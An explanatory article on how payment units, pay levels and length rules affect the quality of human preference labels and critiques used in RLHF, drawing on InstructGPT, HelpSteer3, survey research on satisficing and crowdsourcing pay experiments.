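# How payment schemes and length requirements affect the quality of human feedback used to train AI models

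## What human feedback data is and who is paid to produce it

Human feedback data is a record of what people think of an AI model's answers. Developers collect it because a program can't easily check many of the qualities they want from a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), such as whether a story has good pace or whether a beginner would follow an explanation. They pay people to judge the model's answers, then train the model towards the kind of answer those people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

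Raters, also called annotators or labelers, are the people paid to produce human feedback. They mostly produce preference labels, which record which of two responses is better, and critiques, which explain in writing what is right or wrong with a response. Buyers see the label or the text but not the care that went into it, so how they pay raters and what they require them to write could affect the quality of the data a good deal.

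### From a prompt to a trained model

The example below follows one invented item through the steps that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA.

The prompt is a user's question about the temperature at which water boils on top of Mount Everest. Two models answer it. Response 1 is two sentences long and gives a temperature of about 70 °C, with the explanation that the air pressure is lower up there. Response 2 is four paragraphs long, friendly and well organised, but its answer of 100 °C is wrong.

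A rater reads both responses and compares them on a six-point scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". The rater can't choose a tie but can mark both responses invalid. The rater then justifies the choice in one or two sentences, using 10 to 50 words in total. Raters may search the web but may not ask a chatbot. Three to five raters judge each item independently, and the NVIDIA team averages the three judgments closest to each other and rounds the result.

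An annotator may do a good deal of reading to produce a single rating, and developers often simplify that rating further. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who wrote an online textbook on RLHF, points out in its chapter *Preference Data* that projects with finely graded scales have still reduced the ratings to which response was preferred. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be wrong.

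The developer now trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. What connects the scores to the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts it. This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

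Suppose Response 1 scores 2.00 and Response 2 scores 0.61. The difference is 1.39, and e^1.39 is about 4, so the predicted odds that a rater picks Response 1 are four to one, or an 80% chance. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the labels as well as they can. If four in five raters pick Response 1 on items like this one, the gap between the two scores settles near 1.39. The same 80% would result if 60% of raters read carefully and all picked Response 1, while the other 40% clicked at random and picked it half the time. The formula gives the same gap in both cases, so the gap can't be used to tell whether raters disagreed or some did not read.

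In the last step, the developer trains the language model. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired only about 40 contractors to produce the training data. To collect comparisons faster, they had raters rank four to nine responses at a time (nine responses yield 36 pairs), and the reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. In the evaluation, raters preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The small group of contractors strongly influenced the result, and the reward model learned their habits, good and bad, along with their judgment.

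Researchers usually use critiques differently. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, asked raters to name the most important shortcoming of a machine-written summary. A model then rewrote the summary several times using the critique, and the researchers trained on the best rewrite. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, a companion to the preference dataset, trained one model to write critiques as people do and another to edit responses using those critiques. If human critiques contain filler, a model trained on them will presumably learn to produce it along with the useful points.

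### What feedback costs in time

Scheurer and colleagues also timed their raters, and few other projects have published such timings. On a set of 200 Reddit posts with machine-written summaries, raters took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose the better of two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Writing a critique therefore took about three times as long as making a comparison, and nearly as long as writing a summary from scratch.

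Those figures are old and cover short texts. Responses in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, and a rater has to read two of them plus the preceding conversation, so a careful comparison today probably takes longer than a minute. The older averages also exclude anything under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. This sensibly removes people who walked away from the screen, but it also removes the fastest clickers, so the averages are best read as the time feedback takes when raters are at least trying.

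If raters were paid the same fixed sum for a critique as for a comparison, they would make about three times as much per hour from comparisons. Within either task, the quickest way to earn more would be to stop at the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing.

### Who does the work

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Its researchers screened the contractors with a test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Few large projects now seem to run on that scale. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and developers generally buy it through vendors. The developer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the data then arrives in weekly batches. A smaller contract might last six weeks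 and cost around $500,000. Anthropic says in the 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the raters for the general, science and coding items, and Translated, a translation company, managed those for items in other languages. Scale AI's raters tended to express strong preferences, while Translated's more often called a response only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor had trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. If the first explanation is right, a vendor's training can affect the data in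 ways the buyer didn't request.

Online panels are among the cheapest sources of human feedback. For a human evaluation, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $0.01 per comparison. It admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and took the majority verdict of three. At the pace of Scheurer's raters, that pay comes to about 59 cents an hour, and it seems unlikely that workers read much for so little. The labels were the human check on the method's results and were not used to train a model.

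Domain experts are at the other end of the pay scale. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of at least $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. Some of this work is not strictly rating. Some of Mercor's contractors write scoring guides, or rubrics, which developers use to teach models and grade their responses, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

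Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work among the people who do these jobs. The jobs can be short. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026) that she did 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. Such high turnover leaves buyers little time to learn which raters are careful and gives raters little reason to build a reputation.

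Pay also varies widely by place. The job board AITraining.jobs put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, on its page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. The survey *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that data workers there earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms and worked an average of 12.3 hours a week. These averages work out to roughly $1.10 an hour. The comparison is loose because the survey covers content moderators and other data workers as well as raters. Three quarters of its respondents said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

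### What the buyer controls

A buyer who wants better feedback has six main levers, and often pulls them through a vendor.

- Pay level is how much a rater earns, usually expressed as an hourly rate.
- Pay unit is what the money is for: an hour, a finished item (a piece rate) or a whole project.
- Bonuses are extra pay that depends on some measure of the work, such as its accuracy.
- Checks are items or routines that reveal whether a rater is paying attention, for instance a question whose answer the buyer already knows.
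- Length rules set a minimum or maximum for what a rater writes.
- Required reasons oblige a rater to explain a choice as well as make it.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had one group of raters write critiques of responses and a separate group edit the responses to address those critiques. Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally thought needed changing. These bad edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, while good edits of the same responses made them about 33 characters longer. The researchers attribute the shortening partly to incentives, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

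Evidence of this kind is scarce for preference data. Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of what researchers know about the six levers therefore comes from surveys and from research on simpler labeling work.

### Four meanings of "quality"

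People who say they want high-quality feedback can mean at least four things.

Accuracy is whether the rater gets the right answer, when there is one. For example, water boils at about 70 °C on top of Everest, so a rater who marks the response saying 100 °C as the more factual one has given an inaccurate label. Accuracy has no clear meaning when the rater is choosing between two decent poems.

Consistency is whether an item gets the same label from different raters, or from the same rater on another day. Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and Scheurer and colleagues' contractors agreed 70% of the time.

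Informativeness is how much the developer learns from the feedback that they could not have learned more cheaply. "Response 2 is worse" is less informative than "Response 2 gives the sea-level boiling point".

A rater is honest if they report what they think, even if they are mistaken. A rater who hides a sound opinion because they expect the other raters to disagree is not being honest.

A buyer should decide which of these to test for based on the raters' role, as the philosopher Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). If raters stand in for the developer's staff, it makes sense to compare their labels with the staff's. If they stand in for the public, disagreement may accurately reflect the public's views, and a buyer who treats it as error loses that information. Raters do not always know which role they have. US data workers' complaints in *Ghost Workers in the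 AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, include "unclear evaluation metrics".

The four can also conflict. A rater who always picks the longer response will pick Response 2 on the Everest item, and will pick it again next week. Two such raters will agree every time, far more often than InstructGPT's contractors did. Yet the developer learns nothing from their labels that a word counter couldn't show, and on this item they are wrong. If three such raters are on a panel of five and the other two look up the boiling point, a rule that keeps the three closest judgments could well discard the two from the people who checked.

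It's hard to say how often that happens. When Wang and colleagues inspected early critiques for HelpSteer3, the outliers tended to be mistaken, which supports the rule. HelpSteer3-Preference has an agreement score of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its creators acknowledge that the score is partly due to the same filtering, so it can't show that the remaining raters read carefully.

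## Minimum-effort answering, and how it differs from honest disagreement

In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that when a good answer would take a lot of thought, some survey respondents satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough. Satisficing describes how someone reaches an answer, so a rater who satisfices can still be right. On the Everest item, a rater who glances at the two responses and clicks the shorter one gives the same label as one who looks up the boiling point.

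### Four steps, and how raters cut them short

Survey researchers commonly break answering into four steps. A careful rater would go through them on the Everest item roughly as follows.

- Comprehension: the rater reads the user's question, the buyer's instructions and both responses.
- Retrieval: the rater gathers what they need to judge the responses. Survey respondents mostly search their memories, but a rater may also search the web for the boiling point.
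- Integration: the rater weighs what they found, for instance whether a wrong temperature matters more than a friendly tone.
- Mapping: the rater turns that judgment into one of the options on the screen, such as "better" or "much better".

In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps with less care. A rater might skim Response 2, vaguely remember that water boils at 100 °C, and prefer that response. In strong satisficing, people skip retrieval and integration. They read the question superficially and pick an answer that looks reasonable. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) treats full effort and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, so there is no sharp line between skimming a response and not reading it.

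Strong satisficers often look for a cue to an answer they can choose easily and, if necessary, defend. In a preference task, formatting is an obvious cue. The response with headings and bullet points is often the better one, and few reviewers would object to a rater who chose it. Always picking the response on the left takes even less effort, but is harder to defend if anyone looks at the pattern.

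People who do read can still have a milder preference for the left. When survey respondents see a list of options, they tend to look for reasons in favor of the first one, and by the time they reach the later ones they may be tired or already satisfied. Krosnick found that whenever a study of visually presented options detected an order effect, the effect favored the early options. When interviewers read the options aloud, it usually favored the last ones.

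Another shortcut is to give everything the same score, which survey researchers call nondifferentiation or straightlining. Krosnick reports that ranking items produces more reliable data than rating them separately, and that the gap in validity closes once researchers remove the people who gave everything the same rating. That is some reason to prefer comparisons to separate scores, although a rater can still straightline a comparison scale by marking every pair "slightly better".

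Many of these habits shift answers in the same direction, so they do more damage than they would if they cancelled out across people. *Satisficing*, an early report from the long-running US General Social Survey, suggests that satisficing can "dramatically distort" the conclusions researchers draw from correlations between answers.

### What makes satisficing more likely

According to Krosnick's theory, people satisfice more when the task is harder, when they are less able to do it, and when they are less motivated to do it well.

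There is fairly good evidence that question difficulty and respondent ability affect minimum-effort answering. Order effects are stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills and, in some studies, for harder questions. The same is true of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question asserts, which adds about ten percentage points to agreement on average.

The evidence on motivation is less clear. Tired respondents take more shortcuts, as the theory predicts. But Krosnick also reports that order effects and acquiescence were no stronger among people who thought the topic unimportant or felt less strongly about it, even though one would expect them to be the least motivated.

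Krosnick's list of motives includes enjoyment of thinking, the personal importance of the topic and the belief that the survey will be useful. It doesn't include pay, which is presumably near the top for raters. But money mostly affects motivation, which is one of the three drivers. A bonus won't help a rater who can't follow the proof they are judging. The buyer would then do better to hire a mathematician or split the proof into shorter pieces.

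### Other explanations for a suspicious label

A rater's label might look wrong for reasons other than satisficing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should ask whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The table draws on their categories and adds satisficing, honest minority views and fraud.

| Explanation | What the rater is doing | Same answer on a repeat? | Likely remedy |
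|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Could form a view, but stops early | Depends on the shortcut | More motivation or an easier task |
| Non-attitude | Has no view, but answers because the task demands it | Usually not | Drop the item or allow "no preference" |
| Preference made up on the spot | Weighs whichever considerations come to mind | Often not, especially if the wording changes | Ask about specific qualities separately |
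| Honest minority view | Reads carefully and disagrees with most people | Yes | None needed |
| Misread criteria | Carefully answers a different question from the one the buyer meant | Yes | Clearer instructions |
| Fraud | Deceives the buyer about who or what did the work | Varies | Detection and removal |

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Respondents have even offered opinions on things that researchers invented. Surveys can offer a "no opinion" option to avoid such answers, and people do use it, but Krosnick found that it doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. He also found that people who choose it often give meaningful answers when an interviewer presses them. Some of them seem to have been satisficing, so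 a buyer can't assume that everyone who clicks "no preference" lacks one.

A preference made up on the spot carries more information than a minimum-effort answer. One person in Ghafouri and colleagues' data rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have seen the neutrality as balanced one time and evasive the other. Someone who misreads the criteria gives more stable ratings. If a rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the buyer meant "emotionally supportive", their labels will be consistent but wrong for the buyer's purpose.

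Fraud differs from satisficing in that the rater deceives the buyer about the work itself, for instance by letting a friend or a script do it. The two can be hard to tell apart. Some survey respondents, for example, learn to answer "no" falsely to avoid the follow-up questions that "yes" brings up.

A rater who always picks the shorter response might be a strong satisficer, since length is visible without reading. They might also sincerely think that chatbots ramble, have taken an instruction to reward concise answers too far, or have written a script that counts characters. In all four cases the labels would be the same, and the rater would pass a test that shows them the same pair twice. A pure non-attitude is unlikely, because the choices follow a rule.

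To distinguish minimum-effort answering from honest disagreement, the buyer needs information beyond the ordinary labels. Response times help a little, since nobody reads two 1,700-character responses in five seconds, but a long time doesn't prove that the rater read them. A better test includes pairs where the shorter response is useless, such as a single irrelevant word. A rater who merely dislikes rambling would still reject it, unlike one who looks only at length. If the rater passes, the buyer can state in the instructions that length doesn't matter. A rater who had misread the criteria should then change their choices, while one who sincerely finds short answers better has no reason to.

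Even when raters sincerely prefer short answers, the buyer of the feedback may or may not want that preference. It depends on whether the raters are meant to represent the public or the developer's staff.

### How closely labeling resembles a survey

Most evidence on satisficing comes from surveys. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that this evidence should also help people who collect training data.

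1. Answering a survey question well takes several steps of mental work, and people take shortcuts. Eye-tracking studies show, for example, that respondents don't read all the options in a "select all that apply" question.
2. A labeling task asks for similar work in a similar form. The labeler sees some material and a question about it, usually with a fixed set of answers, much as in a web survey. Eckman and colleagues use the screen that InstructGPT's raters saw as their example.
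3. Survey researchers and AI developers both need answers that reflect people's real judgments, from a suitable range of people.
4. So designs that encourage shortcuts in surveys are likely to encourage them in labeling too, and developers should test for this.

Decades of research support the first part, and the third seems hard to dispute. The second is the weakest, and Eckman and colleagues concede several differences there.

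Labelers judge similar items again and again, while survey respondents answer many different questions. The repetition could make labelers more accurate through practice or less careful through boredom, and Eckman and colleagues cite work supporting each possibility. Labelers can also often stop when they choose, whereas a survey ends when the questions run out. That might reduce fatigue if tired labelers leave, but those who need the money may well continue.

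Unlike survey respondents, who usually answer questions about themselves, labelers usually judge something else. This matters because answers about opinions are more sensitive to wording than answers about facts. Preference data contains both matters of opinion, such as a choice between two poems, and matters of fact, such as a choice between two temperatures. The analogy with surveys is probably closer for matters of opinion.

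Surveys and rating tasks also differ in purpose and pay. A pollster wants to know what share of a population holds a view, while a developer wants a model that predicts labels for new items. Many survey respondents get little or nothing for their answers, but raters depend on the buyer's approval for their income, so they have reason both to be careful and to look careful.

Two of the three, Eckman and Kreuter, worked with others on an experiment that provides direct evidence that a survey finding carries over to labeling. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific, an online research panel, to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts, and three people labeled each tweet in each layout. They then trained a separate language model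 on the labels from each layout and tested how well it predicted held-out labels from all five. In the table, chance accuracy is 50%.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
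| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

People who saw both categories on one screen used each of them least. Survey researchers would expect this, because people given a "select all that apply" list often tick one box and move on. But the hate speech button came first on that screen, so stopping after one tick would explain the missing offensive-language labels better than the missing hate speech labels. Kern and colleagues suggest another possibility, that seeing the categories side by side made people overthink the difference between them.

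Task order also affected the labels. When people went through all their tweets twice, they used whichever category came second less often than people who started with it. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

Eckman and colleagues call the experiment a clear example of a survey finding that improves training data. Kern and colleagues are more cautious and say their results don't show that any of the five layouts is best. That caution seems right, because the one-screen layout gave the worst model for offensive language but a middling one for hate speech. Also, because nobody knows how many of the tweets really are hateful, "accuracy" here means agreement with other labelers. Still, the experiment shows that layout alone can change the share of positive labels by seven percentage points, so the analogy with surveys is worth taking seriously.

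### Two models of a half-hearted rater

Specifying how low effort affects a label helps in designing payments. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models effort as a number θ between 0 and 1 that the rater chooses, and gives two versions of this model for preference labels.

In the guessing model, the rater does the job properly with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would pick the better response with probability p, then

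P(picks the better response) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

If a careful rater gets an item right 80% of the time, a rater working at half effort gets it right 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.65).

In the noise model, the rater is a bit less reliable on every item. It is the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section with the difference in scores, d, multiplied by θ:

P(picks the better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θd))

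Half effort shrinks the gap in the Everest example from 1.39 to 0.69, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. In general, half effort reduces the odds to their square root.

With only 65% and 67% to go on, a buyer would struggle to tell the models apart. Easier items separate them.

| Careful rater is right | Guessing model, half effort | Noise model, half effort |
|---|---|---|
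| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% | 67% |
| 99% | 75% | 91% |

On a nearly obvious item, the rater who sometimes guesses is wrong a quarter of the time, and the uniformly noisier rater is wrong about one time in eleven. These two patterns correspond loosely to strong satisficing on some items and weak satisficing on all items. A buyer who wants to measure effort therefore learns most from items with near-certain answers, which is one of the criteria Liu and colleagues derive for gold questions.

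Liu and colleagues use a simpler model for written work, in which quality follows a bell curve centered on the rater's effort. They present it for raters who write or edit responses, but it could also describe critiques.

In both models of preference labels, low effort makes a rater's choices closer to a coin flip. This describes a rater who always picks the left response, provided that the buyer shuffles the positions, because the better response will then be on the left half the time. But neither model describes a rater who always picks the shorter response, because that rater is wrong whenever the longer one is better, and a reward model can learn this pattern.

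### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of weak or missing preferences in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people in the US $15 an hour to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them helpfully. The goal was to study disagreement, so nearly two thirds of the prompts were meant to fall in the middle of the harm scale.

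In 44 cases in PRISM, someone rated the same model's identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion or failure to read, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent. They also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. By that standard, a bored rater who moves the slider arbitrarily to get past a greeting counts as having a non-attitude, so some of the 25 may be satisficing.

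PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but it has three pairs that make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for a pair about reverse-engineering software, and 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Krosnick's theory predicts more shortcuts on the technical prompts because they are harder to judge. But a conscientious rater who knows nothing about reactors might also have to rely on how alarming the words sound.

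Ghafouri and colleagues think inattention is unlikely to fully explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among raters who passed attention checks. Li and colleagues had excluded eight other participants for failing such checks, and those who remained gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones 6.6. These averages rule out the possibility that a large share of raters clicked at random, but not weak satisficing, because someone who skims can still tell a prompt about a car bomb from one about a résumé.

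The most striking result comes from removing inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the theme labels on which three language models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

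Random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than raters above the median did. The researchers then simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the high-inconsistency raters flips this majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

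According to the paper's appendix, labels flip on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the raters remains, and on another 11 when only the less consistent half remains. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines the results of two opposite filters. The other headline number, 13 points, is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that.

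Some flips would also happen by chance, because many PluriHarms prompts are near the cutoff, where a panel of five can easily fall on either side. The simulation did not include a random half of the raters for comparison.

### Did the filter remove noise or opinions?

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 13-point gap as a sign that unstable raters bias harm labels towards permissiveness. Age, gender, education, politics and personality barely predict a rater's inconsistency ratio, so the filter doesn't seem to remove any particular demographic group. This is some evidence that the filter is fair.

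But it does remove people with a particular view, since raters with high ratios tend to find the prompts less harmful (the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score is −0.65). That view can be sincere. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm, so prompts on one theme can range from innocent to alarming. If five prompts about burglary went from how locks work to how to break into a house unheard, a careful rater might score them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. Those scores vary about as much as the rater's scores in general, so the ratio comes out near 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as weak or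 absent preferences. A rater who sees the word "lock" and gives all five an 85 has a ratio of zero, which would count as highly consistent, so the filter would keep this rater and might drop the careful one.

This could also explain part of the 13-point gap. Someone who gives a high score to nearly everything on a worrying theme will have both a low ratio and a high average.

So the filter probably removes some noise, some permissive opinions and some careful distinctions, in unknown proportions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on the ratio would improve a reward model. They also accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences, so scores for borderline harms are a poor guide to how noisy ordinary preference data is.

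A cleaner test would have the same 100 people rate the same 150 prompts again a few weeks later. If the permissive raters gave similar scores the second time, they were probably expressing a minority view. If their scores changed a lot, the case for filtering them out would be much stronger.

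## How much raters are paid, and for what unit of work

Raters paid per comparison can earn more by rushing, while raters paid by the hour can't. Suppose a careful comparison takes 60 seconds and a careless one takes 15. At 25 cents a comparison, a careful rater does 60 an hour and earns $15, while a careless one does 240 and earns $60. A rater paid $15 an hour earns $15 at either speed.

The amount of pay and the unit of pay are separate questions, although people often confuse them. Researchers have studied the amount many times but hardly ever the unit.

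### What a purely selfish rater would do

The table compares four units of pay for a hypothetical rater who wants as much money as possible for as little work as possible, and whose buyer never checks the labels. Each rate is set so that a careful rater earns $15 an hour. The figures for critiques are based on a rater who can write either 10 useful words or 40 words of filler a minute.

| Unit | Rate | Careless rater earns | Easiest way to earn more |
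|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 25 cents a comparison | $60 an hour | Spend less time on each comparison |
| Hour | $15 an hour | $15 an hour | Report more hours |
| Word | 2.5 cents a word of critique | $60 an hour | Write filler |
| Whole project | $150 for 600 comparisons | $60 an hour | Finish early and take another job |

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing without rewarding care. The selfish rater could click after 15 seconds and rest for the other 45, or drag each comparison out to five minutes and raise the buyer's cost to $1.25 a label. The buyer might respond with a quota, but a quota of 120 comparisons an hour leaves 30 seconds for each and turns the hourly wage into a piece rate of 12.5 cents.

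Raising a piece rate doesn't help with this rater. At 50 cents a comparison, careful work earns $30 an hour and careless work earns $120, so being careful now costs the rater $90 an hour instead of $45. Refusing to pay for bad labels doesn't help much either, unless the buyer catches most of them. If the buyer catches a share q of the careless labels, the careless rater earns

240 × $0.25 × (1 − q) per hour

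This falls to the careful rater's $15 only when q is 75%, and the same is true at any piece rate.

The threat of being fired gets stronger as pay rises. A rater who could earn $14 an hour elsewhere would lose only $1 an hour if fired from a $15 job, but $11 an hour if fired from a $25 job. If raters are selfish, this is the best argument for generous pay, but the threat works only if the buyer can spot bad work and has more work to offer.

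Real raters are not purely self-interested. Davies and Fafchamps (2025) ran an online experiment in which employers offered a contract and workers could decline it, accept it and work hard, or accept it and slack off. Self-interest predicted some choices well, but others were more consistent with workers returning a favor or wanting to do the job properly.

Many workers also seem to have an hourly wage in mind. A worker in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* explains that people try to make each task pay a decent hourly rate, so they probably rush an underpaid task and want to give good data for a generous one. Someone aiming for $12 an hour can spend 75 seconds on a 25-cent task, 30 seconds on a 10-cent task, and three seconds on a one-cent task, which is what a project in the first section paid for each comparison. If raters think like this, a higher piece rate does improve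 their work, at least until it covers the time a careful judgment takes.

### Whether higher pay improves answers

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for simple jobs on Mechanical Turk, such as putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters. Higher pay led people to do more work but did not improve its quality. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis et al., 2021) describes a similar result from Michael Buhrmester and colleagues, who offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task. The low offers took longer to attract people, but the data was about as good even at the equivalent of 25 cents an hour.

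Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) studied workers in the US and India and concluded in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* that pay rates have "virtually no detectable influence on data quality". But in *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, Litman found across 30 studies that low-paid workers were more likely to quit partway and spent less time on each question.

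These findings can both be true because of how survey researchers often measure quality. Buhrmester's team, for example, used internal reliability, which is high when a person answers related questions in similar ways. Someone who gives the same answer to every statement in a list of similar ones can score well on this measure without reading them.

In *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) paid 364 people $2, $4, $6 or $8 each to follow a simulated election campaign and vote, which could take up to an hour. Pay had no consistent effect on who signed up, how quickly they did so, how much they read about the candidates or how they judged them. In the $2 group, 88% passed one attention check and 86% passed another, while everyone on higher pay passed both. The gap was not statistically significant and didn't reappear later in the campaign,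 when Andersen and Lau expected underpaid people to flag. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

Buyers have a clearer reason to pay well when they need the same raters again. For *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (2021), Auer, Behrend and colleagues hired 359 people to complete a half-hour questionnaire and invited them back weeks later to repeat it. Total pay for the two rounds ranged from $1 to $10. The return rate was 18% in the lowest-paid group and 70% in the highest-paid group.

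Pay had no significant effect on how many attention checks people passed. People who earned more in the first round did better on another measure of quality, the similarity of their answers to the personality questions in the two rounds. But this could be measured only for the 151 people who returned, so pay may have changed who was in the sample as well as how carefully they answered.

*Assessing Crowdsourcing Quality through Objective Tasks*, by Aker, El-Haj and colleagues, provides the clearest sign that pay can improve accuracy. Workers answered ten maths problems or ten general knowledge questions for about $4, $8 or $10 an hour, with 25 workers in each version. The table shows average scores out of ten.

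| Questions and format | Country | $4 | $8 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | US | 9.88 | 9.64 | 9.44 |
| Maths, typed answer | US | 9.28 | 9.28 | 9.40 |
| Maths, multiple choice | India | 8.30 | 9.16 | 9.80 |
| Maths, typed answer | India | 8.24 | 8.52 | 9.44 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | US | 9.25 | 9.30 | 9.07 |
| General knowledge, typed answer | US | 9.32 | 8.88 | 9.00 |
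| General knowledge, multiple choice | India | 8.23 | 7.69 | 9.42 |
| General knowledge, typed answer | India | 8.12 | 9.40 | 9.29 |

Aker and colleagues conclude that higher pay is generally better for quality. Their results support this only for India, where the average score rose from 8.2 at $4 to 9.5 at $10. In the US it fell from 9.4 to 9.2. Their table allows 24 comparisons between two pay levels. Six were statistically significant, all of them in India, and about one would be expected by chance.

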